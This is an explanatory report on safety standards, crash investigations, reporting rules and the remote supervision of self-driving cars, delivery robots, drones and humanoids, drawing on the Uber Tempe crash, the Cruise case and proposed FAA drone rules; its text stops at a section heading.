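| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces | Committee draft | Places open to the public, aircraft and road vehicles |

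According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), driverless trucks must have brakes that engage automatically when the power fails and can stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. ISO (2023) lists that edition's main changes, which are to its scope, definitions and tests, and mentions no accident. The 2026 draft revision, as ISO (2026) describes it, still excludes trucks intended for public zones and refers their makers to ISO 13482.

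The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 was the first major one since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Work on it therefore began around 2017, before Herzberg's death.

None of these documents fully covers delivery robots. ISO 3691-4 excludes public places, and the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 sets no requirements for service robots that take part in road traffic, according to ISO (2024). Delivery robots take part in traffic whenever they cross a road. UL 4600 could fill part of the gap, since UL intends it to extend to other autonomous vehicles, including light drones, but its detailed prompts are about cars.

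Service robots may touch people, so their safety also depends on how hard they hit. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, a September 2026 study, describes tests in which engineers drove a Pepper robot, intended for a public library, into devices that imitate the stiffness of human tissue. In autonomous mode, the robot's target speed was 0.3 m/s. Under remote control it went faster, and the impact exceeded the acceptable force. A speed limit that applies only in autonomous mode therefore does not protect people when an operator is driving the robot.

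### When stopping is not safe

Protective fields work for slow machines that are safe once they are still. Even braking at the 0.92 g that police measured in Tempe, and with the same 0.3-second reaction time, a car at 45 mph needs about 28 metres to stop, roughly three times the 9-metre protective field of the indoor scanner. On a city street, a field that long would often contain parked cars and people on the pavement who don't intend to cross, so the car would hardly move. The car has to predict which people and vehicles will enter its path, and ATG's software did that badly. Bansal and colleagues' safety layer is a compromise, since it ignores labels but still checks whether an obstacle could reach the car's path in time to matter.

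A drone with rotors can hover only if it has power and working controls, and one with fixed wings has to keep moving to stay up. If a safety system cut the power to a 2 kg drone 30 metres up, the drone would hit the ground with almost 600 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. That is about seven times the energy of a 50 kg delivery robot moving at 1.8 metres per second. A drone's safest response to a fault may be to hover, fly home or land, depending on what is underneath.

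Humanoid robots fall over when their power is cut. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up would release about 530 joules as it fell, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. A maker can keep the motors on so the robot stops walking but keeps balancing. The balancing software then becomes part of the safety system, whereas a warehouse truck's brakes work even if its software has crashed.

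The draft standard ISO 25785-1 addresses this problem. It covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to the proposal that led to it, published by BSI, the British standards body, companies were already using these robots, but ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings.

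### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that it dismissed several of his safety concerns and risk-reduction proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

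In his suit, Gruendel alleges that impact tests on a model called F.02 produced forces more than double those needed to break an adult skull, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He says he had given the company a detailed safety roadmap.

*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports Figure's reply that it had dismissed the engineer for "poor performance" and would refute his allegations in court. Figure had not yet filed a formal answer when Mike Kalil published *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post about the complaint.

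Gruendel's allegations resemble Robbie Miller's warning at Uber, since both men told executives about a danger at a company that was in a hurry. The cases have no known link, and Miller complained largely about drivers' conduct, while Gruendel's complaint is about the robot's strength. Strength is easier to check, because an independent laboratory could measure the force of F.02's arm much as the engineers measured Pepper's impact. The result would not show why Figure dismissed Gruendel.

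## Government rules on testing and reporting

Companies can choose whether to follow standards such as J3018 and UL 4600 unless a government requires them to. When Elaine Herzberg died, Arizona did not require a company to show that its tests were safe as long as someone sat in the driver's seat. Other governments have since introduced rules on testing self-driving cars and reporting crashes, but few of those rules apply to other robots.

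### Arizona before and after the crash

In December 2016 Uber began giving rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit that California requires. It argued that the cars were not legally autonomous because a person had to monitor them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. Uber obtained a California permit the following March, but Tempe remained one of its main test sites.

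Ducey's August 2015 executive order allowed companies to test automated vehicles with or without a person inside. Its only requirement for the driving system was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, be able to direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. The order did not tell the state's transport department to ask companies for an application.

Ducey signed a second order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. The order required a company testing an empty car to send the department a written statement that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could bring itself to a safe state if its system failed, and was registered and insured. According to the NTSB, the department had no process for checking these statements. A company with a person in the car only had to follow the laws that applied to everyone else, so Uber never filed anything.

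The order therefore relied on the person in the car as the safeguard. Research on automation complacency gives good reason to doubt that safeguard, and ATG had already caught drivers using phones.

On 26 March 2018 Ducey told the transport department to suspend Uber's testing. He had no permit to withdraw and did not name a rule that Uber had broken. He wrote to Uber's chief executive that the company had failed to meet his expectation that it would put public safety first, and that he was alarmed by the crash video, which made the road look much darker than it was.

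The suspension applied only to Uber. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that other developers could still test in Arizona the same way ATG had. By then Ducey had set up a research institute to advise on policy, and in 2021 the legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into law. Companies testing empty cars must give the state a plan for how police and firefighters should handle the cars. A car with a licensed driver who can take over still needs no safety review.

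### The NTSB's recommendations and the replies

The NTSB made six recommendations to the bodies that could act on the problems it had found.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require anyone testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Declined in March 2020; still open |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how companies monitor safety drivers | Declined in March 2020; still open |
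| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers | No reply by March 2023; still open |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No reply by March 2023; still open |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt such a process | Closed in December 2020 as acceptable |
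| Uber ATG | Finish its safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after Aurora had bought ATG |

The responses listed for the recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona come from a letter that NTSB (2023) sent to the federal truck-safety agency. In it, NTSB classified NHTSA's response as "unacceptable". As of August 2026, NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* listed closing dates only for the recommendations in the last two rows.

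A safety self-assessment is a company's own account of how it handles 12 topics, such as detecting objects, falling back to a safe state and recording data. NHTSA introduced these reports in 2016 and suggested that it might later make them compulsory. They were voluntary under its 2017 guidance, and NHTSA did not approve or reject them. The guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring drivers was "reasonable and appropriate".

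In its reply to the board, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such reports for safety. It said voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to advance transparency and safety, and that it would reconsider the recommendations once there was more consensus.

NHTSA had a point, since nobody had a pass mark for a car's ability to recognise people. The NTSB had anticipated this objection. In its report, it accepted that such a measure would be hard to develop and concluded that regulators should therefore look at all of a company's safeguards together. Pennsylvania was already doing something similar. Six developers had applied for its testing permits, and the state asked all six for more documents or explanation before approving them. This shows that officials could find gaps in a safety plan without an agreed test, though it does not prove that the permits made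 testing safer. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured the effect of state rules.

A compulsory report might have helped in Tempe if someone had asked ATG how often it reviewed its driver videos, because the company could not document the answer. The report would probably have changed nothing if NHTSA had simply filed it. The second recommendation to NHTSA therefore matters more than the first.

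The NTSB also asked states to act because the usual division of regulation doesn't suit self-driving cars. NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but in a test car the vehicle does much of the driving. Sumwalt told the Senate that, as of June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary at first, although all six developers applied for one. In 2022, the state passed a law that made its approval compulsory.

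### What car companies must report

Three years after the crash, NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes, but still not safety plans. On 29 June 2021 it issued a "standing general order" to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day.

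The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and gives companies five days. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and one of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
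- an airbag went off;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the car had an ADS.

Companies must report less serious crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, a company reports a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or hit something. A company cannot wait to verify a crash before reporting it, because a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

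The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the changes as streamlining. A company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported, unless it has materially different information (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). That should make crashes easier to count. The longer reporting deadline makes little difference for a death already on the news, but could matter for an injury that nobody outside the company has noticed.

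The $1,000 damage threshold can exclude crashes that point to a braking problem. In most of the incidents that ATG logged before Herzberg's death, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. If that happened today and caused $800 of damage but no injury, ATG would not have to report it. Repeated minor rear-end crashes are one of the few outward signs that a car is braking for no reason, the problem that led ATG to restrict its emergency braking.

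NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative of what happened. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. It also covers only crashes, so a company that catches its drivers watching television doesn't have to report it if no crash occurs.

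The order does not mention the Tempe crash, and it covers driver assistance as well as self-driving cars, so the crash was at most one influence on it. Robbie Miller, who warned Uber's executives five days before the crash, is listed among the companies subject to the 2025 order as chief executive and chief safety officer of the self-driving company Pronto AI.

### Federal law in late 2026

Six months before the crash, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have ordered NHTSA to require safety assessments from developers. The Senate never passed its own version, and Congress still has not enacted a general law on automated vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* explains that federal safety standards assume a human driver. By mid-2025, NHTSA had completed only one rule related to automated-vehicle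 technology and relied mainly on investigations and recalls.

In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* committed to creating the first federal safety standards for "automated vehicle competency", which do not exist yet, and to removing what it calls unnecessary barriers. That same month, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still stated that the federal government had no risk-management requirements for testing on public roads.

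The next opportunity is the highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which the leading Republican and Democrat on the House transport committee introduced in May 2026. It would authorise $580 billion over five years, according to NACo (2026), the national association of county governments. The committee approved it that month with only one vote against from each party. Safety groups object to its provisions on automated vehicles, which Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, describes as clearing the way for a rapid rollout of untested vehicles. This is the critics' description, published by Streetsblog, an outlet that campaigns for walking and public transport.

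After Democrats won the House in November, campaigners urged them to drop the bill. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, replied that he would not start from scratch. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, but Larsen's reply suggests that much of it will return.

### California and the Cruise crash

California's permits gave its regulators much more power over a company than Arizona's governor had. A company testing in California with a safety driver must train its drivers, have them actively monitor the car, test under controlled conditions first, and report collisions. It must also report each year how often the system disengaged or the driver took over. Critics of the annual reporting rule point out that a developer can improve its numbers by making the system less likely to hand over control.

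The state's power became clear after a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it in full, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented the officials from seeing it properly.

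On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said the main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, and $1.5 million to NHTSA because its reports under the 2021 order had left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. These sums were tiny for a company on which General Motors had spent billions of dollars. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more because it could no longer run the service, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis that December.

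The case also shows that fast reports are not always accurate. Cruise met the one-day deadline that applied at the time, but its report was misleading. The rule worked in the end because regulators obtained the full video and could punish the omission.

The evidence that a California-style permit would have saved Herzberg is weak. Uber held a California testing permit when she died, and none of the conditions listed above would have forced it to put a second person in each car or review its driver videos. California's approval did not prevent the Cruise crash either. The state could, however, respond after a crash. Uber let its permit expire at the end of March 2018, and the DMV told the company that any new application would have to address the findings from Arizona.

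### State and city rules for delivery robots

American states began to legalise delivery robots before the crash, and most of their laws were similar. They let the robots use pavements and crossings, limit their weight and speed, and require them to give way to pedestrians. Operators usually must also put their contact details on the robot and carry liability insurance, typically $100,000. The table shows the original limits in five states.

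| State | Year passed | Maximum weight, empty | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 2017 | 50 lb (23 kg) | 10 mph |
| Florida | 2017 | 80 lb (36 kg) | 10 mph |
| Ohio | 2017 | 90 lb (41 kg) | 10 mph |
| Washington | 2019 | 120 lb (54 kg) | 6 mph |
| Pennsylvania | 2020 | 550 lb (249 kg) | 12 mph on pavements, 25 mph on roads |

Arizona passed its own delivery-robot law in 2018, during a legislative session that was already under way when Herzberg died. The law follows the same general pattern.

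The later laws in the table allow heavier robots, so the Tempe crash does not seem to have made legislators more cautious about weight. An empty robot at Pennsylvania's weight and speed limits for pavements has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, 16 times as much as one at Virginia's. Washington's law, however, is stricter on speed. Companies do not necessarily build robots up to the legal limits. A consultant who worked on a four-city pilot in 2021 says that the robots have since become smaller and slower, according to KIRO 7's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026).

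States also differ on whether a person must control or monitor the robot. Virginia's definition covers robots that can operate "with or without" a person doing so. Washington requires an operator to control or monitor the robot, but one person watching a dozen robots on a screen could arguably meet that requirement. Neither state requires a company to show that its supervision works. Like Arizona's orders on cars, these laws mostly describe the machine and are written on the assumption that the person will supervise it properly.

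Cities have often been stricter. In December 2017, three months before the crash, San Francisco restricted delivery robots to a small number of test permits, which limited them to 3 mph and required a human close by. Toronto banned them from its pavements in 2021. Vancouver began a pilot in 2026. That year in Chicago, where the robots were already running, thousands of people signed a petition asking the city to pause deliveries and provide more safety data. Robots there had got stuck in snow and crashed into glass bus shelters.

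These disputes are mainly about blocked pavements, broken property and a lack of information. Unlike car testing in Arizona, a pilot has an end date, and a city can refuse to renew it if a company withholds data.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union, by contrast, has one law for many kinds of machine. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in June 2023, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots, mobile warehouse robots and, generally, delivery robots that do not need approval as road vehicles. It excludes most cars and drones, which have their own rules.

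Three of its requirements deal with problems that also appeared in Tempe:

- An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed area or be able to detect people, domestic animals and any other obstacle nearby. The maker cannot leave out an obstacle because the software has no label for it.
- The machine must have a supervisory function that alerts a remote supervisor to present or impending danger and lets that person stop it. If this function is not active, the machine must not run. ATG's car, in contrast, drove on while its safety driver looked away.
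- If a safety function uses machine learning that can change its own behaviour, the maker must have an outside body assess it before sale. For many other machines, makers can assess themselves.

The regulation has its own weakness, because a supervisor can receive an alert and still not be paying attention. It applies when a company puts a machine on the market or into service, so it does not work like a permit that a city can withdraw if the machine performs badly. The regulation has no known link to the Tempe crash. It updates a law that predates modern machine learning.

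A separate EU law, the Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation after an injury.

### Who has to report an injury

In the United States, the duty to report an injury depends on the kind of machine that caused it.

| Machine | Who must report | To whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | The maker or operator, if NHTSA has served it with the order | NHTSA | Death, hospital treatment, any strike on a pedestrian or cyclist, and certain damage | Five days for the most serious crashes |
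| Delivery robot | Usually nobody, under federal law | Sometimes a city, as a permit condition | Varies | Varies |
| Small drone flown under the standard commercial rules | The remote pilot | The Federal Aviation Administration | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property | Ten days |
| Factory or warehouse robot | The injured worker's employer | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or its state counterpart | Death, admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | Eight hours for a death, 24 hours otherwise |

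Delivery robots fall through a gap in NHTSA's order. It applies to vehicles made "primarily for use on public roads", and a robot that spends most of its time on the pavement may not qualify. The duty also starts only when NHTSA serves the order on a company. Its 2025 list includes Nuro, which makes small driverless delivery vehicles for the road, and Refraction.ai, but not the pavement-robot companies Starship, Serve and Coco. (Nuro's chief legal and policy officer on that list is James Owens, who signed NHTSA's 2020 letter declining the NTSB's recommendations.)

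Reporting requirements for the same injury depend on the type of robot involved. If a self-driving car knocks someone over, and the person breaks a wrist and goes home from the emergency department the same day, the company must report it to NHTSA within five days, and the public can look it up. A drone pilot probably would not have to report the same injury, because what the FAA considers a "serious" injury usually involves a hospital stay. If a factory robot injured a worker this way, the employer would have to record the injury in its own log but not notify the government immediately. If a delivery robot caused the injury, there may be no official record.

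Workplace rules protect employees, so they may also leave out a visitor injured by a warehouse robot. A university worker's claim that a delivery robot backed into her in Tempe came to public attention through a lawsuit. The maker of a humanoid robot sold for home use would have to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but those reports would not produce a count of injuries.

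These gaps distort comparisons between machines. Self-driving cars have the broadest reporting rule, so they will seem to hurt more people than machines whose minor injuries go unrecorded. A company that runs delivery robots can truthfully say that federal data show no injuries, but almost none would be recorded if they happened.

Even deaths involving robots are hard to count. Larry Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 in the national records of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017. He had to search the records by keyword, so he would have missed any death in which the robot was recorded only as a "machine".

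Interpreting injury counts also requires knowing how much the machines are used. Ten injuries in a million deliveries is a much better record than ten in a thousand, yet neither NHTSA's order nor the drone and workplace rules in the table require companies to report how much their machines operate. Cities could fill part of this gap for delivery robots without waiting for Congress by requiring companies, as a condition of each permit, to report every injury and the distance their robots travel.

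## Remote supervisors of delivery robots and drones

State laws on delivery robots mostly assume that a person will supervise the machine, but let the company decide how. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, sat in the car she was meant to watch and could reach the brake pedal. A remote supervisor does a similar job over a video link, often for several machines at once, and may be looking at a different robot when one gets into trouble.

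### Four ways to supervise from a distance

Companies use four arrangements, often in combination:

- Continuous watching: a person follows one robot's video for the whole trip and steps in if necessary. This is closest to Vasquez's job.
- Help on request: the robot drives itself and sends a request when its software cannot resolve a situation. The person might confirm that a crossing is clear or choose a way round some roadworks, while the robot still does the steering. Engineers call this remote assistance.
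- Remote driving: a person steers and brakes the robot through the video link.
- Fleet oversight: one person follows many robots on a screen and deals with whichever needs attention.

Remote supervisors who step in only when a robot requests help can address only the problems its software detects. In Tempe, Uber's software wrongly predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's way, so it would not have requested help until it was too late.

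### One intervention, step by step

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out how a person takes over a self-driving car remotely, using a process that experts reviewed. It goes roughly like this:

1. Alert. The car, which has been sending data about its surroundings all along, notifies a waiting operator.
2. Connection. The operator checks and confirms the notification, then connects to the car.
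3. Understanding the scene. The operator works out from the video and other data what the problem is.
4. Decision. Once the car has reached a safe state, the operator chooses what to do and takes over.
5. Command. The operator sends driving commands, monitors how the car carries them out, guides it back to a safe state and returns control to the software.

The fourth step shows that this process is meant to get a car moving again after it has made itself safe, not to avoid a collision two seconds away.

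Companies publish little about how long the steps take. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a summary by a company-research firm, puts the handover of control at the delivery-robot maker Coco at under 300 milliseconds, but that covers only the link and not the supervisor's reaction time. The best comparison for reaction time is research on drivers taking over from automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were doing demanding side tasks. A remote supervisor would probably take longer than 2.72 seconds, because they lack the seated driver's view, feel of the car's movement and memory of the last few seconds of road.

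If a remote supervisor with the reaction time of the average seated driver had been responsible for Vasquez's car, braking would have started about 3 seconds after an alert, including 0.3 seconds of delay from the communication link. The car had to be braking hard by about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg, so the software would have had to send the alert about 4.4 seconds before impact. At that point it classified her as an unidentified stationary object outside the car's path. It did not sound its actual alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

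People take much longer in less urgent work. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) reports an experiment in which robots pushed objects aside to reach something behind them, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for a person's input. A delivery robot stopped beside a parked van can wait that long, but a car at 45 mph would travel about 300 metres in that time.

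### How many robots one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate, which they call fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to put it right. The number of robots one person can handle is then

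fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

If a delivery robot runs for nine and a half minutes between problems, and each problem needs 30 seconds of a person's time, the estimated fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) is (570 + 30) ÷ 30, or 20. The estimate rises quickly as robots improve. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured laboratory robots that ran for between 17 and 41 minutes for every 21 to 45 seconds of human help, which gives fan-outs of between about 33 and 119. The paper itself calculates only the share of time one person would spend helping ten such robots (8.5 to 30.8 per cent), and notes that averages like these do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once.

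Several robots will often need help at once, even when one person supervises only a modest number. If each delivery robot needs help 5 per cent of the time and one person supervises ten, there is a 37 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that when one robot requests help, at least one of the other nine also needs it. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because robots waiting for help add to the queue. With 20 robots, the supervisor would have to work without a pause and could never clear a backlog.

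These calculations also assume that the robots run into problems independently. If a downpour or a closed street stops all ten at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes for help.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the average time a robot waits for help (WT) to the formula, making fan-out NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1. A robot may wait because the person is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. The paper also cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The table applies both points to the delivery robot above.

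| Assumption | Robots per person |
|---|---|
| No waiting at all | 20 |
| No waiting, but the person is busy at most 70 per cent of the time | 14 |
| Average wait of 30 seconds | About 10 |
| Average wait of 60 seconds | About 7 |

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on a simulated military mission in which each person supervised four highly automated drones, changing plans when something unexpected happened and approving the release of weapons. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67 per cent, and the largest cause was people failing to notice that a drone needed help. At the highest level of automation, people only had to deal with exceptions, so queues should have almost disappeared. Capacity still fell by 36 per cent because people lost track of what was going on. This fits the research on automation complacency, since people can lose track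 as easily when they have little to do as when they have too much.

More robots also make each intervention slower. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides the interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the fleet grows. In the 2019 experiment with robots in clutter, one person guiding four robots at once needed at most 25 minutes for 20 tasks instead of up to 100, but the robots succeeded less often.

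The deeper safety problem with fan-out is that it relies on averages and ignores how soon help must arrive. Uber's car had driven itself for 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg. If a driver needs three seconds to intervene, the formula gives (1,140 + 3) ÷ 3, or 381 cars per person. Yet Uber's operator had only one car to supervise, looked away, and did not prevent the crash. Fan-out is a reasonable guide for robots that can stop and wait safely, but nearly useless for those that cannot.

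### What delivery-robot companies do

Serve Robotics' robots drive themselves and send a request to a human supervisor when the surroundings are ambiguous, and the company estimates that they can handle more than 80 per cent of their environment alone, according to Sherwood News. Coco, by contrast, began with remote operators who drove its robots with Xbox controllers. Starship, the third large company in the field, aims for more than 99 per cent autonomy with remote help as a fallback, R&D World reports.

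Those percentages are shares of the environment rather than of a supervisor's time, so they can't be converted directly into staffing ratios. A robot that covers 99 per cent of its route alone may still need someone to check every difficult crossing, so one person cannot necessarily supervise 100 such robots.

The actual ratios are mostly secret. According to BTW Media, Serve discloses neither its ratio of supervisors to active robots nor how often its production deliveries need help. Jaimin (2026) says the same of Starship in *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, an essay on the economics of delivery robots. According to the essay, Starship reports that its 3,000 robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day with nobody actively watching. The share of crossings that urgently need a person isn't public, but if it were one in 10,000, that would be about 12 a day.

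The companies have a commercial reason to keep secret how many robots or drones each supervisor oversees, because that ratio largely determines labour cost per delivery. They have the same reason to raise the ratio. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) made a similar choice when it removed the second person from each test car so that it could run more cars.

Coco is now moving away from remote driving. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported in February that the company's new model operates autonomously and can use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 mph where the law allows. At that speed, a robot covers about 17 metres in the three seconds that a quick remote supervisor might need to react. So the robot's own software has to brake in an emergency, and the supervisor handles what happens afterwards.

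### The proposed US rules for drones out of sight

Commercial drone pilots in the United States must normally keep a small drone in sight, and a certified remote pilot in command is responsible for the flight. A company that wants to fly beyond the pilot's sight must apply for permission case by case. On 7 August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for such flights at or below 400 feet.

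The proposal shifts responsibility from the pilot to the company. Pilot Institute, a drone training company, quotes the FAA's reasoning that, as drones become more autonomous, the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease". The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two roles that take the pilot's place (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight"):

- The operations supervisor answers for overall safety and security, including the training of staff. Pilot Institute quotes the proposal as making this person "the final authority" on the safe operation of all the company's drones.
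- The flight coordinator oversees the aircraft directly and intervenes if necessary. This person needs at least five hours' supervised experience with the particular model.

Neither needs a pilot's certificate. The coordinator also has limited controls, because the proposal calls for "simplified user interaction", in which software keeps the drone stable and the person gives few commands.

The FAA proposed requiring makers to state in their manuals how many drones a coordinator may oversee, rather than setting one ratio for all. The agency would judge plans for flying several drones at once case by case. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 drones, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but that limit applies to the company's fleet, not to one person's workload. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which requires a safety management system like the one the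 NTSB urged ATG to finish.

Letting the maker set the number of drones per supervisor makes sense if the maker knows best how often its drone needs help. But the maker also sells more drones if each customer needs fewer staff, and the waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured depend on the customer's control room as much as on the aircraft. The proposed working limits also look generous, allowing up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of rest in every 24. The daily limit covers the whole working day, not only time at a screen, but ATG cut its drivers' time behind the wheel to four hours a shift after the Tempe crash.

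The rule is late. An executive order set a deadline of 1 February 2026, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, attributes the delay to a dispute over who gives way. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in much low-altitude airspace, and in January the FAA reopened public comment on that point. The agency sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress had separately required a final rule by 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed that deadline too, and the review was still going on the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text is not public, so the two roles may still change.

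### Could a remote supervisor be blamed as Vasquez was?

Some remote supervisors could be found criminally negligent in Arizona, because the state's definition of criminal negligence doesn't require a person to be in a vehicle. Someone whose job was to watch one robot's video for a whole trip, and who watched television while it ran into a child, would be in much the same position as Vasquez. Someone steering the robot remotely would have even less excuse.

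A supervisor who only answers requests is much harder to blame. If no request arrived, the supervisor did not know about the danger and had not caused that ignorance, which is an excuse on Devitt's account.

Fleet oversight falls somewhere in between. If a supervisor with twelve robots received two requests at once and dealt with the wrong one first, a prosecutor would have to show a gross departure from what a reasonable person supervising twelve robots would have done, and the company chose that number. Unlike Vasquez, a remote supervisor could also often show in their defence that nobody would have had time to intervene.

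The FAA's proposal would make the company answerable to the regulator, but that does not stop a prosecutor from charging an individual or a newspaper from blaming one. The operations supervisor is especially exposed, because that person would hold "final authority" over perhaps 100 drones without controlling any of them in flight. This comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone. The flight coordinator, by contrast, would oversee flights directly and be named on the flight record, but would have few controls.

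Some drone pilots would rather keep the old arrangement. DroneXL (2025) published a proposal to make the remote pilot in command the only required role for simple, low-risk flights under human control, partly to keep accountability clear. That works when one person flies one drone. If software is flying twenty, a named pilot is easy to blame but may not have been able to prevent the accident.

### Records that would show who had control

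In Tempe the car itself held both the software's log and the video of the driver. In a remote operation the evidence is split between the robot, the network and the supervisor's workstation. To settle who had control, an investigator would need:

- the control mode at every moment (software, remote assistance or remote driving), as logged by both the robot and the workstation;
- the times at which the robot sent an alert, the alert appeared on the screen and the person responded;
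- the video as the supervisor saw it, including delays and dropouts, since the robot's own recording may be clearer;
- every command, with the times at which the workstation sent it and the robot carried it out;
- the number of other robots assigned to that person, and any requests that were waiting;
- where the supervisor was looking, if the company monitors that.

The robot's and workstation's clocks also have to agree, because a half-second difference could make a prompt command look late or a late one look prompt.

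The FAA's proposal would require companies to record the date, time, duration and path of each flight and the names of the staff assigned to it, so an investigator could count how many drones a coordinator had in the air when an accident happened. Companies would also have to report losses of control or communication. The FAA's summary does not list alerts, commands or the supervisor's video among the records. Drone makers would have to collect flight data and keep it for at least two years, and that data might show some of the commands.

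State laws on delivery robots generally do not require logs like these. Even good logs would come from the company with the most to lose. In Tempe, NTSB investigators could check ATG's data on the car's movements against data from Volvo's own modules. When a company builds its own robots and employs its own supervisors, the only second source may be the mobile network, whose records could at least confirm whether the connection dropped.

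## Liability when other robots injure people

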